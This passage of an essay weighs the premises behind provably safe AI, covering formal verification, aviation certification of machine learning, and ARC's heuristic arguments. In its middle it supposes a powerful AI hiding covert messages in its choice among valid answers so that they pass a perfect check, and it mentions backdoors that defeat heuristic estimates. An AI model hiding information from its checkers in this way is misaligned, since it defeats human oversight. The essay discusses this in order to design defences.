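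One of Omohundro's examples, a weight on a spring, shows how this works. Let m be the weight's mass, k the spring's stiffness, x the distance from the resting position and v the velocity. The energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx².

Its rate of change is v(ma + kx), where a is the acceleration. A spring obeys ma = −kx, so the energy never changes. Since ½mv² can't be negative, ½kx² is at most E, and the weight never gets further from rest than

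√(2E/k).

Suppose m = 1, k = 4, and we know only that the weight starts between 0.9 and 1.1 from its rest position, with a speed of at most 0.1. Then the energy E is at most 0.005 + 2.42 = 2.425, and the distance never exceeds about 1.10, however long the weight swings. The bound still holds if we forgot about friction, since friction only removes energy, but it fails if someone pushes the weight.

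This refutes the claim that guarantees always need complete data or hold only for short periods. But it depends on finding a quantity like E, and none is known for brains or economies. Ammann limits the approach to areas that chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a broader objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Developers who prove that an AI is safe according to a world model and a specification have only moved the problem, because they still have to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Ammann answers that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes people write them down. That is an advantage because engineers can test a written assumption or design a monitor to detect violations, though the assumption may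 still be false.

Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the hope of useful and reliable world models "risible". The commenter likes the idea of monitoring a system while it runs, but says this would be pointless if anyone believed in the guarantee. This overlooks that the guarantee is conditional. For example, a proof might show that a car is safe if its brakes work, and a monitor would check whether they do. The commenter does have a point about language, though, since "guaranteed safe" doesn't mention any condition.

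A powerful AI might also hide something harmful in answers that pass a perfect check. Suppose 1,024 timetables meet a railway's specification. The AI can send a hidden 10-bit message by choosing one of them, and a thousand such answers can carry a small program. Ammann would require a proof that no other answer meets the specification. The AI could then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit.

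But most practical tasks have many acceptable answers. Designers could require the first valid timetable in alphabetical order, but proving that no earlier one is valid may take far more work than checking a single timetable. Ammann suggests settling for a limit on how much information the choice among valid answers can carry.

Finally, Dickson asks how the user of a machine can know that it is the one the proof describes. With a chatbot on the internet, the user can't inspect the hardware. Ammann proposes tying each proof to its system cryptographically and running the system on tamper-resistant chips. But devices costing under $1,000 have extracted secret keys from processors, which suggests that this work is unfinished.

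### Premise 4: builders will accept the loss

In 2019 Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, described what he called "the bitter lesson" of 70 years of AI research. Researchers kept building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but search and learning, general methods that could use more computation, eventually outperformed those programs by a wide margin. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. If the pattern continues, AI systems built from structures that people understand will perform worse than systems built without that constraint.

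Ammann reads the lesson more narrowly, as a warning against hand-coding how to solve a problem. A specification doesn't prescribe how an AI solves a problem, and a search for programs and proofs can use as much computation as is available. AlphaProof supports this reading, because it learned and searched on a large scale while Lean checked its proofs.

The reply works well for designs that check the output of an unmodified network, but badly for designs that restrict the network, which is closer to what Sutton warned about. Training networks to make their properties easier to prove barely reduced the accuracy of small networks that classify digits, but it reduced the accuracy of a photograph classifier by about 20 percentage points.

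Even a modest loss is hard for a company to accept alone, because doing so gives its rivals an advantage. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, reports estimates that models anyone can download are three to 12 months behind the best ones. Even if every leading company adopted verified designs, people could get an unverified model of similar ability within about a year. ARIA gave a similar reason for reducing its Safeguarded AI programme.

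Ammann expects the cost to fall as developers reuse world models and specifications across AIs. Omohundro is more pessimistic about timing and thinks society will replace its insecure infrastructure only after large AI-powered attacks. Although he is one of the strongest supporters of provable safety, he doesn't expect builders to accept the cost voluntarily.

But some industries already accept such costs. Aviation regulators require that a failure that would destroy an airliner happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Software that could cause such a failure has to pass the strictest of several sets of checks. Since 2011, the industry's standards have let manufacturers replace some tests with proofs, which Airbus had already done for part of the A380's software. Manufacturers pay for this because they can't sell the aircraft otherwise. How much loss is acceptable therefore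 depends on whether the regulator allows a cheaper alternative.

### What aviation asks of machine learning

EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, told its Asian and Pacific counterparts in September that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". It also acknowledged that its traditional method fits machine learning badly. For conventional software, engineers break a high-level requirement down into more detailed ones until they reach the code. A trained network's behaviour depends on its data, and engineers may be unable to describe it fully this way.

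Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) explain in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the industry wants such networks anyway because they could help with problems that conventional engineering can't readily solve, such as seeing in poor visibility. Often, nobody can write a full specification for these problems.

The rules are unfinished. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, covering AI that assists people or works with them under human oversight. Public comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to specific parts of aviation. In June, EASA also released draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

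The engineering standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is also late. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it. A draft went out for comment in August 2025, with publication planned for June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with a separate report on reinforcement learning due in mid-2027.

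None of this requires AI to be designed for formal verification. EASA asks for evidence in proportion to the risk, including tests, checks on the training data and monitoring in service. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives for developers but gives no regulatory guidelines on the tools or methods for meeting them.

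Proofs can count as evidence, however. In *IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace used formal methods and statistics on a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. They checked its stability, robustness and intended behaviour against EASA's objectives. The network helps mechanics on the ground, so the project doesn't show that the same methods would be enough for a network that flies an aircraft.

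EASA's position gives developers a reason to design AI tools whose output can be checked. A company that uses an AI tool in safety-related work may not need approval for the tool if something else fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output unchecked, the tool has to be approved to a level that matches the risk. A developer can therefore save a lot of work by pairing an unverifiable model with a reliable checker. This is good evidence that regulation can change what developers find acceptable, though only in an industry whose regulator can keep a product off the market, and general-purpose chatbots have no such regulator.

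### Relaxing the standard of proof

If large networks are too hard to prove things about, researchers could leave the networks as they are and accept something weaker than a proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American non-profit, is trying to do this with "heuristic arguments", which Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu described in 2022. In a heuristic argument, researchers estimate a quantity by assuming that things are unrelated, then revise the estimate when someone points out a connection.

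For example, suppose a network produces a dangerous output only when two internal signals are both on, and each is on for one input in 1,000. With no further information, the estimated chance of a dangerous output is one in a million. If someone finds that the second signal is on in half the cases where the first is, the estimate rises to one in 2,000. A proof could not start from one in a million, because it would first have to rule out every connection between the signals.

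Heuristic arguments could solve the problem that stopped the compact proofs about small transformers from scaling. A proof has to cover the worst combination of all the small unexplained effects, while a heuristic argument would rest on the presumption that they mostly cancel.

The effects may not cancel, because training adjusts all the parts of a network together, and an attacker can create a connection on purpose, as in a backdoor. ARC answers that a striking pattern in a network should have an explanation that someone can find, possibly alongside training. In 2025 it turned this hope into a precise conjecture that every circuit with one particular, extremely unlikely property has a short explanation that a program can check quickly. Under the conjecture, the program also rejects every purported explanation for at least 99% of random circuits.

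The experimental results are modest so far. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated how often small language models produce very rare outputs. Modelling the network's internal activity gave better estimates than simple random sampling, but searching for inputs likely to trigger the output gave better estimates still.

Heuristic arguments would make the first premise less important, because developers wouldn't have to restrict their networks. They might also get around the second, because nobody would have to define "harmful". ARC hopes to explain why a model behaves well on examples that people trust, and then raise an alarm when that explanation doesn't account for a new output. But the method would give estimates rather than guarantees, and a determined attacker looks for the cases where an estimate is wrong. A heuristic argument would be a poor substitute for a proof when people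 can prove a kernel or payment system correct.

### Whether cheap proofs help the case

In 2024 Dickson predicted that AI would give major help with formal verification only once it was superintelligent, if at all. He accepted that AI was getting better at finding proofs, but thought that models and specifications would remain the bottleneck. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs by 2026. They were right, and if anything too cautious, since Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. But Dickson's point about specifications has held up. Anthropic and Theorem could prove so much about existing libraries partly because fuzz tests had already defined what a crash was.

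For ordinary software, the case for designing programs to be easier to verify weakens as proofs take less work. Suppose a proof about a normal program takes 20 person-years, and one about a program designed for proof takes one. If AI cuts the work for both by a factor of 100, they take about 73 days and four days. The special design still cuts the work by a factor of 20, but it now saves ten weeks instead of 19 years. Few companies would accept a slower or less capable program to save that much work.

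Networks are different because the work of verifying them can grow exponentially with the number of undecided units. If each undecided unit doubles the number of cases, making a verifier 100 times faster lets it handle only six or seven more units, whereas restricting the network can remove hundreds. The case for restricting networks therefore mostly holds even if proofs become much easier to produce, unless AI learns to find arguments that avoid case splitting.

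AI also makes software that hasn't been proved correct more dangerous. According to Bengio and colleagues, new models have increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Ammann argues that bug-finding tools help attackers as much as defenders, while a proof helps only defenders. Both points strengthen the case for proving software correct, but they give developers little reason to design it differently.

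### If only some of the premises hold

The weakest conclusion is that verifiable designs deserve research, which requires only that the first two premises might hold for some important systems. The Singapore Consensus supports roughly this conclusion. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It says that methods for proving quantitative safety properties are not currently "common or practical for frontier AI systems" and can't give strong assurances about how such systems behave.

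They nevertheless recommend several research directions, including proving properties of AI-written code and of the software that contains an AI, turning learned algorithms into code, modelling an AI's effects on its environment, and building systems from smaller verified components. The steering committee included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who all co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. The statement that the approach isn't practical yet is more credible because supporters of the approach signed it.

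If the first premise fails for a learned component, builders can still enclose that component in software for which the premise holds. The braking monitor works this way, but this approach still needs a rule that someone can state and a backup that works.

If the second premise fails because nobody can define the harm, builders can often specify a related property instead, such as which files an agent may open or whose signature a machine requires. Proving that property limits what the system can do wrong, but the builders shouldn't present it as proof that the system is harmless.

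If only the fourth premise fails, the other three still imply that a verified design would be safer. The conclusion then applies to governments and insurers more than to companies, because someone has to make unverified designs more expensive or illegal.

The third premise is the most dangerous one to get wrong, because a proof can change what people decide to do. If the premise is false, a proof still removes some failures, which is worth having as long as nothing else changes. But suppose a company would never release an AI with a 10% chance of causing a serious accident. A proof that removes a fifth of the risk lowers this to 8%. If the company then releases the AI because it is "formally verified", the risk to the public rises from zero to 8%.
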